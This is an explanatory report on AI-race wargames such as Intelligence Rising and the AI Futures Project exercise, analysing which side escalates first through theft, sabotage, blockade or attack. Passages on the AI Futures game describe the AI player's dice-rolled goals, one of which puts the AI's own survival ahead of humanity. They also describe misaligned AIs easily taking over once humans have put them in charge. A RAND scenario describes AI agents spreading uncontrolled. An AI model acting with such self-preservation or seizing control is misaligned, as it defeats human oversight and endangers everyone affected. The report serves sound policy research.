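# Wargames and tabletop exercises of AI races: who escalated first, and what that shows about real decisions

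## What these exercises are, and what counts as escalating first

Since about 2017, research groups, think tanks and government teams have run exercises in which people act out a race to very advanced AI. Usually one team plays the United States and another plays China, and other players may play AI companies or allied governments. The teams choose what their side does, the person running the game tells them the results, and they choose again. Play typically stops when time runs out or somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work.

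Some sessions end with one side stealing the other's technology, wrecking its computers or going to war over it. People who worry about a real race most want to know who turned hostile first. The leading side may do so to protect its lead, or the trailing side may do so because it thinks waiting will only make its position worse. Both explanations sound plausible, and people have used the games to support each of them.

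### How a game runs

A wargame is any simulation of conflict in which human choices affect what happens next. Wargames range from military staff exercises with maps and dice to a few people talking around a table. A tabletop exercise, the simplest kind, is a discussion in which people play decision-makers and respond to a scenario in turns.

Each team starts with a briefing on who it is, what it wants and how the race stands. Each turn represents a period of time, perhaps a week or a year, in which the team debates what to do, may bargain with other teams, and then commits to a few actions. It announces some of them to the whole room and passes others secretly to the facilitator, who runs the game, tells the story and usually rules on what each action achieves. Secret actions matter a great deal in AI games because spying and sabotage make little sense if announced.

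Deciding the result of players' actions is called adjudication, and it can be done by judgement, dice or fixed rules. If a team orders its hackers to copy a rival's best model, the facilitator may let the plan succeed because it sounds competent, or because a die came up five. In a game with stricter rules, the plan may succeed automatically if the team has spent enough on its cyber forces.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of such exercises about AI crises. In one scenario on its *Infinite Potential* platform, players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security, during a global cyberattack. In the second of two turns, set about a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known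 motive. They then had to advise the president again. Because all the players represented the same government, an exercise like this can show what an American team recommends under pressure, but not which of two rivals moves first.

### What a game is for

Designers run these games for different reasons, and the reason limits what anyone can conclude from the result.

Designers of a teaching game pick rules that reliably give players a particular experience, such as the discomfort of hearing that a rival is six months from AGI while their own safety team begs for a delay. If most groups then decide to race, the exercise has worked as intended, but this is weak evidence that governments would race, because the designers wanted players to feel tempted to race.

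Designers use exploratory games to find possibilities they have not thought of. They invite people who know the subject, run the scenario once or a few times, and write down the surprises. A single run can show that a move is possible and that an informed person found it attractive, but it gives almost no evidence of how often people would make that move.

To test a hypothesis, a researcher has many groups play the same scenario, changes one thing between them, such as whether the players' country is ahead or behind, and compares what the groups chose. Only this design can show whether being behind in itself makes people more aggressive. It is hard to carry out because a whole room of players may yield one data point, and the players whose choices would be most informative are busy.

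One game can serve several purposes. People play Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI races, largely to learn, and researchers have since searched the records of its sessions for patterns.

### Why either side might strike

In this report, the leader is the side that players believe is ahead in AI, and the laggard (some reports say "runner-up") is the side they believe is behind. In such a race, international relations theorists worry most about a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

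The argument that the laggard will escalate first is the older and more familiar one. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at RAND, makes it in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that states decide whether to attack by comparing war with the alternative, and will start wars they have little hope of winning if the alternative looks bad enough, as Japan did in 1941. He finds it plausible that Chinese rulers facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. Threatening to retaliate against the attacker's own AI industry may not stop them, because a state that is losing anyway might gladly trade "its rook for an opponent's queen".

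Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, turn this into a small formal model. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which means the ability to get its way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. State B has to choose beforehand whether to attack. War costs B an amount *c*. If B waits and A later uses its advantage to threaten B's survival, B loses *V*, which is larger than *c*. If A turns out to be restrained, B loses nothing. Suppose A has promised restraint, and B puts the probability that A's government turns aggressive anyway at *p*. Waiting then costs B *pV* on average, while war costs *c* for certain, so B holds back only if

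*p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

As an invented example, if losing the race to an aggressive rival would be five times as bad as a war now, B attacks once it thinks the chance that A would be aggressive is above 20%, even if it does not hate A. The model assumes that an attack stops A from ever getting its advantage. If bombing or hacking would only delay A by a few months, attacking looks much worse.

The same fear could also lead the leader to attack once it has AGI. In a working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting a monopoly. RAND later published the work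 as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, with the same conclusion.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the RAND paper in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025). The paper's framework has four variables, which are roughly how large and fast the coming shift in power is, how well the available forms of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely when heads of government believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the first-mover advantage (the gain that the first side to build very advanced AI expects) to last. Clark sums this up by saying that a country is more likely to attack "if you're in the lead". The sentence he is summarizing does not quite say that, because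 its "leaders" are the people who run governments on either side of the race. His summary does fit the separate finding about preserving a monopoly.

The four variables also suggest why the leader might be more likely to attack than the laggard. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology matters, and it may have better means of attack than its rival and less to fear from retaliation. The laggard also has the harder target. Mueller points out that crippling America's AI industry by force would take far more than a few small strikes, because the industry is large and includes many separate firms. He adds that any state that expects sabotage, including the leader, may strike first at the capabilities its rival would use to carry it out.

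### Why neither might

Mueller says that for hostile motives to lead to war, deterrence would also have to fail, and notes that many states detest each other but do not fight. War between great powers is usually the easiest kind to deter because the harm it would cause is so obvious. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter and can grow into larger conflicts.

The payoff is also uncertain. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, argues that AGI will not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a first strike or shield itself reliably from a counterattack. If so, coming second is bad for a nuclear state but far from fatal. A laggard might also expect to catch up, or to gain more from copying the leader than from attacking it. Mueller describes China as a possible "fast follower", content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then make better use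 of it. A country with that plan would focus on espionage and find preventive attack counterproductive. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, influential people in China also seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that scaling up today's language models will lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would want to use one to threaten the rival's survival. If each has a 50% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. That is below the 20% threshold in the invented example above, so the laggard would not act.

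It is unclear how reassuring this should be, because governments act on what they believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which lowers the risk of preventive war. It also makes the opposite point that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack, even if the fear is groundless. This complicates the exercises, because a facilitator who opens by telling the room that AGI is real, close and decisive removes the doubts that might have held a real government back.

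### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known forecast of who would attack whom appeared in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

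The Center's AI Safety Newsletter sets out the reasoning. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it can undermine its rivals' security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they will threaten to sabotage the project or carry out the sabotage, and the threat alone may be enough to deter. In a later defence, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe this as a claim about how capable states would probably behave anyway, and say that the right stabilising measures have to go with it.

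This is a forecast that the laggard threatens or sabotages first, and it comes with the unusual claim that the sabotage, or the prospect of it, keeps the peace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply on RAND's Substack about the geopolitics of AGI, rejects that claim. It calls the idea compelling but assesses the dangers very differently, and recommends restraint, mutual assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. The disagreement is over how the target of a threat would react. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to slow down. Mueller gives a reason to worry that it would not. If a rival can trace an attack on its military AI, the attack may convince it that war is coming and that the attacker is a threat it needs to reduce.

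### The escalation ladder

To compare exercises at all, one needs a common scale for hostile acts. A ladder with five steps does the job.

1. **Theft.** One side takes the other's AI secrets without permission, by hacking or through spies. The usual prize is a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can then run.
2. **Sabotage.** One side covertly damages the other's AI work, by cyber or physical means. Corrupting a training run counts, and so does a mysterious fire at a power substation.
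3. **Open threat.** A government tells its rival, in public or through diplomats, that it will use force or do serious harm unless the rival stops.
4. **Blockade or similar coercion.** A government uses its forces to cut the rival off from something it needs, without yet attacking it.
5. **Armed attack.** A government openly uses military force against the rival, for example by firing missiles at its data centres.

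The steps run from hidden to open and from peaceful to violent, but later steps don't always do more harm. Sabotage, for example, can set a country back further than a threat can. Players can also skip steps or return to earlier ones.

Ordinary competition, such as subsidies, poaching researchers and export controls on chips, does not count as escalation here. Mueller similarly defines preventive attack as armed force or associated means such as cyberattacks, as opposed to the tools of normal peaceful competition. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so anyone who counted these controls as coercion would find that America had escalated before most games began.

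Theft is the most debatable step. States routinely spy on each other without anyone calling it an attack, and for Mueller's fast follower theft is a substitute for attack. The laggard also has more reason to steal, since the leader has more worth stealing. If theft stays on the ladder, the laggard will often count as the one who escalated first, whatever its intentions. Blockade is lopsided because of geography. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and of the two rivals, only China is nearby.

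The labels "leader" and "laggard" describe what players believed when they acted, since beliefs drive the choice. The facilitator may know from hidden notes that China has quietly pulled ahead, but if neither team knows it, an American strike that turn still counts as a leader's strike. The labels can also change during play, so a team that was behind in turn two may be the leader when it acts in turn four.

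### One invented game, counted five ways

Suppose the American team begins about nine months ahead, and both teams know it. In turn one, the Chinese team secretly orders its intelligence service to copy the weights of the best American model. The facilitator rolls a die, and the theft succeeds.

In turn two, the American team learns of the theft. The players still believe they are ahead, though by less than before, and they order a covert cyberattack on the cooling system of the Chinese data centre where engineers are improving the copied model. The attack shuts the centre down for months. In turn three, the Chinese team, further behind than ever and fairly sure who attacked it, sends its navy to stop ships from reaching Taiwan. The exercise then ends because time runs out.

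The answer to "who escalated first?" depends on the lowest step that one is willing to count.

| Lowest step that counts | First side to act at that step or above | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Laggard | Copied the model weights |
| Sabotage | Leader | Disabled the data centre |
| Open threat | Laggard | Blockaded Taiwan |
| Blockade or similar coercion | Laggard | Blockaded Taiwan |
| Armed attack | Nobody | No armed attack took place |

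All five rows describe the same exercise. Someone who regards spying as normal statecraft will report that the leader escalated first, to protect its lead, while someone who counts only the use of warships will report that the laggard did, out of desperation. Anyone asked whether the race led to war can truthfully say no.

If the Chinese team had come to believe by turn three that the stolen model put it ahead, the table's rows for open threat and blockade would name the leader instead of the laggard. If the Americans had never discovered the theft, but had attacked the data centre because China was catching up, the table would look the same, even though the attack would be preventive rather than retaliatory. Readers can tell these two cases apart only if the report also covers what the players knew and what they said to each other while deciding.

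The same problem affects the forecasts. Burdette and Demelash judge war, the top step of the ladder, unlikely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage and threats of it, which are on the second and third steps. A game in which the laggard sabotages a training run and nobody fires a missile is consistent with both forecasts.

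## Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a good place to start looking for who escalates first, because its designers have run it dozens of times with opposing Chinese and American teams and published an account of what tended to happen.

The game grew out of a July 2017 visit by Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He and two researchers there, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, tried out a roleplay about the future of AI. The roleplay "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* web page. Avin later developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

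The early games had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles, from presidents to tech executives and campaigners, and could attempt anything they liked. The facilitator decided what happened as a result. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes lessons from more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a basic income that kept most people content, news that somebody had built AGI, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. Estimates of the chance that the AGI was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

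Because every game unfolded differently, the designers struggled to find patterns. So in late summer 2019 they and several colleagues spent five days in Oxford building a version with fixed teams and rules. In the first few structured games, players almost always kept pushing for more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. They also sometimes forgave spying and sabotage once a common threat appeared.

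### How a session runs

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies, usually Alphabet and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu have also been played. Teams most often have two or three people. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the rules, a session has four to six rounds of about half an hour. CSER says each round represents two years.

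A round goes like this:

1. **Talks.** The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. **Policy actions.** Each team chooses two actions, which can be anything its players can think of, such as a treaty, a recruitment drive, a hacking operation or a troop deployment. At least one has to be public. A government that spends one action on winning the next election has only one left.
3. **Research.** Each team divides its AI researchers, or "talent", among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances have to come before which.
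4. **Results.** The facilitator works out all the actions together and tells the story of what happened. Teams learn the results of their secret actions privately.

The tree has two four-level lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. New technologies let a team develop products and capabilities that strengthen it in other ways. For example, a team with a general language model can develop automated propaganda, which adds a point to its soft power.

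Each team has four scores: soft power (influence), hard power (military), cyber power and a budget. Teams draw on these scores when they act, and dice decide much of the rest. A five or six on a six-sided die counts as a success. In the version that Avin and his co-authors described, each unit of talent in a project gave it one die. If a project needs only one success, its chance of working with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)^*n*, which is 33% for one die, about 70% for three and about 87% for five.

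No team sees the others' choices until all have committed, so two sides can attack each other in the same round. A round covers two years, and the rules don't order the actions within it, which makes it hard to say who escalated first.

A team wins by getting one of its four scores three points above the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn, or by safely developing what the designers call radically transformative AI, the top level of the technology tree. This can be either AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of more specialised systems that together can do nearly everything. Everyone loses if a team develops either without sufficient safety measures, or if a shared score for global stability falls to zero. Stability starts at 7 out of 10 and has often dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

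Whether the final system is safe usually depends on a dice roll. Several teams often reach the last level in the final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad outcome for all of them.

### Three facilitators and seventeen forms

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; preprint October 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. It relies mainly on the memories of three facilitators. Avin ran 20 of the games, Fox ran 19 and Gruetzemacher ran 15, including some they ran together. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the study.

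After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the game's early, middle, late and end stages and rating how prominent each of eleven themes had been. Military actions or threats were one theme, and espionage and cyber operations were another. The facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

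The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not run any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. The facilitators then separately answered three questions in writing, about lessons for policymakers, recurring storylines and how their own views had changed. Saeri led a session in which they grouped the answers on a shared online board and discussed what each group meant.

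The three facilitators wrote their lists before comparing them, which makes this procedure better than an informal conversation about old games. But the authors acknowledge that the lists were not independent, because the facilitators had been swapping lessons for years. The authors also note that people who both design and run a game push its story in particular directions, intentionally or not. The facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

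Memory is also a problem, because a missile strike in the last ten minutes is much easier to recall three years later than a game in which two teams exchanged complaints and ran out of time. The written forms could correct for this only if the facilitators filled them in for a representative sample of games, and nobody can tell whether they did.

The players were mostly people with some interest in AI. In at least 10 games more than half worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. The clients included four AI companies, two insurance companies, seven think tanks or NGOs, and many universities and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The client list includes no governments, though three games come under "other". Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain,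 7 were in the United States, 8 were fully remote, and none were in China.

### From theft to armed attack

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' remarks fit unevenly onto the five-step escalation ladder, which runs from theft to armed attack. The researchers did not use the ladder or organise their findings around who escalated.

| Step | What happened in the games | How often | Which side |
|---|---|---|---|
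| Theft | Teams copied model weights and research secrets | One of the most common events across all games | Governments more than companies; both blocs |
| Sabotage | Runner-up blocs launched cyberattacks to halt a rival's project | "Quite a few games", a figure that covers other kinds of attack too | Chinese or American runner-up |
| Open threat | No separate finding | Not stated | Not stated |
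| Blockade or similar coercion | China blockaded or seized Taiwan's chip industry | Chips drove China's moves in about a third of recent games | Mostly China; who was ahead is not stated |
| Armed attack | China attacked after American firms neglected safety; a few games went nuclear | "Sometimes" for China's violent responses | China, when American firms led; not stated for nuclear use |

Theft was close to universal. Players hacked each other's laboratories from early in the game, and some used older methods. One Chinese government team bribed Chinese nationals working for Western AI firms. Victims often learned only near the end that their years of careful progress had benefited their rivals as much as themselves.

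Late in a game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, and the bloc with more cyber power could steal what it lacked. This worked even against companies and governments that had pooled their defences, because the dice could still favour the attacker. These are the clearest examples of laggards stealing, since the thief was behind in AI. The paper otherwise reports only that espionage was widespread.

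A late theft could erase the leader's advantage in a single turn. Sometimes the blocs then attacked each other, sometimes they negotiated, and sometimes neither reacted and both went on to roll for safety. The facilitators regard the theft of a leading lab's secrets as one of the most likely triggers of a conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. If so, the laggard may escalate first, by stealing, and the leader may then turn to violence to win back its lead. The facilitators do not say which side usually attacked after a theft.

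In "quite a few games", the side that was second in technology attacked the front-runner to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. This sabotage is the finding that comes closest to showing who escalated first. The attackers, whom the facilitators called "bad losers", were usually a bloc of a government and its companies, either China with Tencent or the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft.

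The runner-up attacked in "quite a few games," but an attack need not mean war. In the facilitators' example, the Chinese government and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing the final technology, either from its public research or by spying. They respond with a cyber operation meant to halt the work or put them in a position to steal it.

Many players seem to have felt that hacking broke fewer rules of good conduct than using troops did. The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armies, and suggest that this is because teams could do it in secret. A team can't match a rival's build-up, or negotiate about it, if it doesn't know the build-up is happening.

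The study reports no findings on open threats, including whether players threatened sabotage or whether anyone backed down in response. The facilitators rated military actions and threats under one heading, so their ratings do not distinguish a government that warned its rival from one that bombed it. This is a pity, because according to the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, threats of sabotage alone might keep the leader in check.

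**Blockade and similar coercion** mostly concerned Taiwan, where the chip manufacturer TSMC has its main factories. Teams rarely made much use of hard power before the final turns, and when they did, it was usually over Taiwan. In the facilitators' example, China blockades Taiwan's chip exports, which slows the American companies and provokes an American response that makes the world less stable, but the fighting does not spread. The facilitators conclude that Taiwan often comes up without deciding the outcome, and that cutting off chips slows AI progress but does not stop it.

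Elsewhere in the study they give a more alarming account. In around a third of the most recent games, compute, meaning the chips needed to train and run AI, was the leading factor in what China did about Taiwan, and led its military to invade and seize TSMC's factories. They do not say how many games count as recent. The sentence could mean that a third of those games included an invasion, or that chips were the main motive in a third and an invasion followed in some of them. If China got the factories working again, it could also gain chips for itself.

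An invasion like this is an armed attack on Taiwan, but it affects the United States like a blockade, because it cuts off the chips American companies need without striking America. I would count it on the fourth step of the ladder unless American forces join the fighting.

The facilitators also mention a naval blockade of China but give no details. Only the American side would have had much reason to impose one. The United States may well have been ahead at the time, since the facilitators say American companies generally start with an advantage in talent. If so, the leader was coercing the laggard, the opposite of the pattern they stress.

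Armed attacks came mainly near the end of games. When both governments left their companies alone, American firms tended to pull ahead and often neglected safety, which sometimes provoked a violent response from China. The facilitators say Chinese military attacks were more common when the race had narrowed to two American firms competing so hard that they ignored or played down safety. In a few games somebody used nuclear weapons, but the facilitators do not say who, or whether that side was ahead.

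China was clearly behind in the games where two American firms led, but its players may have attacked either because they feared American dominance or because they feared that a carelessly built system would endanger everyone, including China. An attack is preventive only if it is made for the first reason.

The facilitators say they have frequently seen strong safety efforts come to nothing in the endgame because states that were behind started a conflict to prevent a rival's values and dominance from becoming permanent. Carelessness by American companies may make an attack more likely, but the leader's work on safety did not reliably prevent one in these games.

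### Broken agreements and final deployments

Breaking a treaty is not on the ladder, but in these games it often came shortly before the fighting. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final technology together. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply or cheat, and told it how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. Agreements drafted in a hurry near the end of a game often collapsed into cyber or military conflict within minutes.

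A team with large research resources is quite likely to be at or near the front. Suppose an American company signs a treaty but secretly continues its research, and China finds out and hacks its data centres. On the ladder, China escalated first, as the laggard. The Chinese players would say the Americans started it, and many people in the room would probably agree. Counting only hostile acts makes the side that reacts to a broken promise look like the aggressor.

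A team that was behind had little reason to wait, because no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games, and many players were already worried about AI safety when they arrived. Some players did pause AI development before anyone had reached AGI. The facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe, but admit that such pauses may be less realistic.

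### No count of who attacked

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of attacks by laggards or by leaders. They say that runner-ups attacked in "quite a few" games, that states behind in the race "frequently" wrecked good safety work by starting conflicts, and that China's response was "sometimes" violent. These descriptions overlap, and "quite a few" of the 43 games could mean eight or 25.

The study has no corresponding entry for leaders who attacked. Leaders may have attacked rarely, since a team about to win by finishing its project has less reason to start a fight. They may also have attacked without the facilitators finding it striking enough to list, because an attack by a team about to lose makes a better story. Comparing how often each side attacked when it had the chance would require counts for both.

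In one of the facilitators' examples, the US government and Microsoft launch a joint cyber operation against a secret Tencent project to develop and deploy radically transformative AI. The facilitators use it to illustrate that the success of secret research often depends on who is better at hacking. They do not say who was ahead.

If Tencent was closer to finishing, the Americans were behind, and the example fits the "bad losers" pattern with the countries swapped. If Microsoft was closer, the Americans were protecting a lead, which is what Burdette and Demelash expect of a state that wants to keep a monopoly on AGI. Given the secrecy, it is also quite likely that the American players believed they were ahead until their spies found the project, and concluded that they were behind just before they attacked.

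The operation's purpose is also unclear. It could have been meant to copy Tencent's work, destroy it, or both, so this brief example could describe theft by a player who was behind or sabotage by one who was ahead.

The facilitators could probably settle some of this with the 17 forms they already have, each of which contains a narrative of one game. A reader who did not know the theories could record who committed each hostile act, what they did and who seemed to be ahead. Seventeen games is a small sample, but a count would be more precise than "quite a few".

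### Why the facilitators fear the side behind

The facilitators say that running the games has significantly increased their concern about an AI race, and especially about a direct military conflict over AI. Their reasoning resembles the argument for preventive attack. Players expect the first state to get radically transformative AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. As deployment approaches, the runner-up sees a threat to its existence and feels justified in doing something risky while it still can. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), drawing on the 2024 version of the study, reported that governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action.

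The facilitators think a prior agreement could remove much of the fear. If one system is going to dominate, they consider it critical to guarantee autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments, so that the winner of the race would let the loser keep its own government and values. They say that without this guarantee, the danger of military escalation to stop the winning system greatly increases.

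In Patell and Guest's model, a guarantee of autonomy is meant to lower *p*, the laggard's estimate of the chance that the winner will turn aggressive, but it does so only if the laggard believes it.

The facilitators ask what would stop China from going back on its word if it promised to let Western states build their own systems and then reached the goal first. They say both sides would need technical safeguards built into the AI itself, and inspections to verify them. That would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive national security technology to a degree the facilitators call unprecedented. They also doubt that states with unfinished territorial ambitions would sign, and mention Russia, the two Koreas and China's claim to Taiwan.

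They also have to say what autonomy would include. If China let Western states survive but stopped them from building advanced AI, those states might have to rely on Chinese systems that reflect Chinese government principles, such as censorship. The facilitators, who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, say they have become more accepting of China "winning" a race, especially if Western states keep their autonomy. They consider that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

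The games support this proposal less directly than they support the fear. The facilitators describe no game in which a guarantee of autonomy kept a runner-up from attacking. They saw laggards attack when no guarantee existed, and inferred that one would have helped. Teams often cheated on other agreements, which gives some reason to doubt that inference. But a guarantee differs from an agreement to slow down because the loser does not have to give up anything for it. The winner has to keep the promise after the game would normally have ended.

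The results also call for caution because few players were Chinese. Most came from the United States and Europe, and the facilitators found that they were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and that confidence in a role did not necessarily make the portrayal accurate. The games therefore largely show how Westerners imagine a Chinese government would react to falling behind. The facilitators also describe the teams playing China as relatively consistent and serious about safety, but that observation is based on the same players.

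### Later games and the missing player study

In 2023 the designers of Intelligence Rising added a "policy tree", a set of options for governing AI that works like the technology tree, and they left all games that used it out of the 43-game study. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has since taken over the game. According to its *Trustees' Report* (2024), it had increased its capacity to deliver the game by using trained facilitators. Some of these newer facilitators may have had no part in the design. If they also see runners-up attack, the pattern is less likely to come from three people's storytelling habits. Gruetzemacher and colleagues said they hoped to share the newcomers' lessons, but no such account seems to have appeared.

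By March 2025 the company teams could include OpenAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and a full game took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. This fits what the facilitators had seen in the 43 games, where a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and agreements. Gruetzemacher wanted to run the game for members of the Trump administration.

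CSER says that the Intelligence Rising team surveyed participants before and after play, observed the games, and would "shortly" publish a series of academic papers based on the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mentioned a separate effort to measure the game's influence on players through surveys and interviews. Neither the papers nor the results of the separate effort seem to have been published as of December 2026. The surveys may show whether playing makes people more worried about a race or more willing to cooperate, but judging by the designers' descriptions, they were not set up to record who attacked whom.

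## The AI Futures Project's exercise and players' accounts of it

Players' own accounts exist for a few sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, but not for Intelligence Rising. The organisers had run the exercise about 25 times by April 2025, when they published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast of a race to superintelligence between an American company and a Chinese one.

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, he said about 100 games had been played so far. That is more than twice as many as the Intelligence Rising study covered, but nobody seems to have published a list of who did what in them.

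### How a session runs

A session takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. Each person plays one actor, such as the American president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with a dozen people in which one player was the president, another was his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Kokotajlo says the public, which is also part of the story, usually gets very angry and doesn't accomplish much.

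Play normally starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human. Some later versions start in 2028, 2029 or 2030, but always a few months before AI takes over AI research. Six or seven turns cover about a year.

The organisers ask players to do what they think their actor would realistically do, so a player should attack only if the real government probably would. Intelligence Rising has conditions for winning, so a team there may attack simply because attacking is good strategy. It is unknown how well players follow the organisers' instruction after three hours in character.

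One person plays the AI systems and often chooses their goals at random. Adler played this role and rolled dice to determine his AI's values. It was not evil, but if forced to choose, it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. In another session, the player drew from a range of goals that included aligned ones (those the AI's makers intended), misaligned ones and mixtures of the two. Kokotajlo mentions games in which the AI player simply decided that the AI was aligned after all.

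The share of games that end in an AI takeover depends partly on the odds the organisers set for the AI being misaligned. Kokotajlo says that by the last turn a misaligned AI could usually take over easily, because the human players have put it in charge of so much. Suppose the dice make the AI misaligned in half of all games, and a misaligned AI takes over four times out of five. The AI would then take over in 40% of games. If the organisers raised the chance of misalignment to three in four, the figure would rise to 60%, even if the human players behaved the same way.

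A facilitator from the project's team narrates events and decides what happens. Players can attempt almost anything, so many rulings are quick judgements, and at least one player wanted a more faithful response to people's cleverer plans. The public descriptions contain few rules. When the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one reader asked whether anybody had written up how the exercise worked.

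In the exercise, AI abilities grow at the pace of the forecast whatever the players believe, and this affects who attacks. In the invented example for Patell and Guest's model, the laggard had three doubts: whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether its rival was about to get one, and whether the rival would then turn aggressive. Together these put the danger at one in eight, below the 20% at which the laggard would attack. The exercise's premise largely removes the first two doubts, leaving a 50% chance that the United States would turn aggressive, well above the threshold. A Chinese player could therefore reason correctly and strike in the game, while a real government with the same values held back.

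### The theft comes before the first turn

Every standard game begins after China has stolen the American company's model and started running its own copy. The side that is behind has therefore already escalated first, but no player made that decision. The organisers say they start there because it is the last point in their scenario that feels close to a robust prediction. They think it unlikely that any AGI company's security will become good enough to stop China in the near future.

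The theft comes from the scenario, in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, leads and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows. Chinese intelligence agencies have collected OpenBrain's research secrets for years, but the model weights are harder to get, and the agencies expect to have only one chance. They can steal the current model or wait for a better one and risk OpenBrain tightening its security first. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research.

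The White House works out who did it, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has moved much of its computing power to a single site and cut it off from outside networks. By October 2027, when the story splits into two endings, it has reached the following point on the ladder.

| Step | What happens in *AI 2027* | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
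| Theft | Chinese spies copy Agent-2 | China, the laggard |
| Sabotage | The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent | United States, the leader |
| Open threat | Both sides move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious | Both |
| Blockade or similar coercion | Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan | Nobody |
| Armed attack | The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres | Nobody |

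A standard game starts in April 2027, so the American sabotage has also already happened. A player who knows the scenario starts out believing that China stole first, that America retaliated, and that hacking no longer works against the main Chinese site. If the American player still wants to stop DeepCent, the next option is missiles. In the scenario, OpenBrain's executives say that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably take a military strike. Good cyber defences may therefore make the leader's next step more violent.

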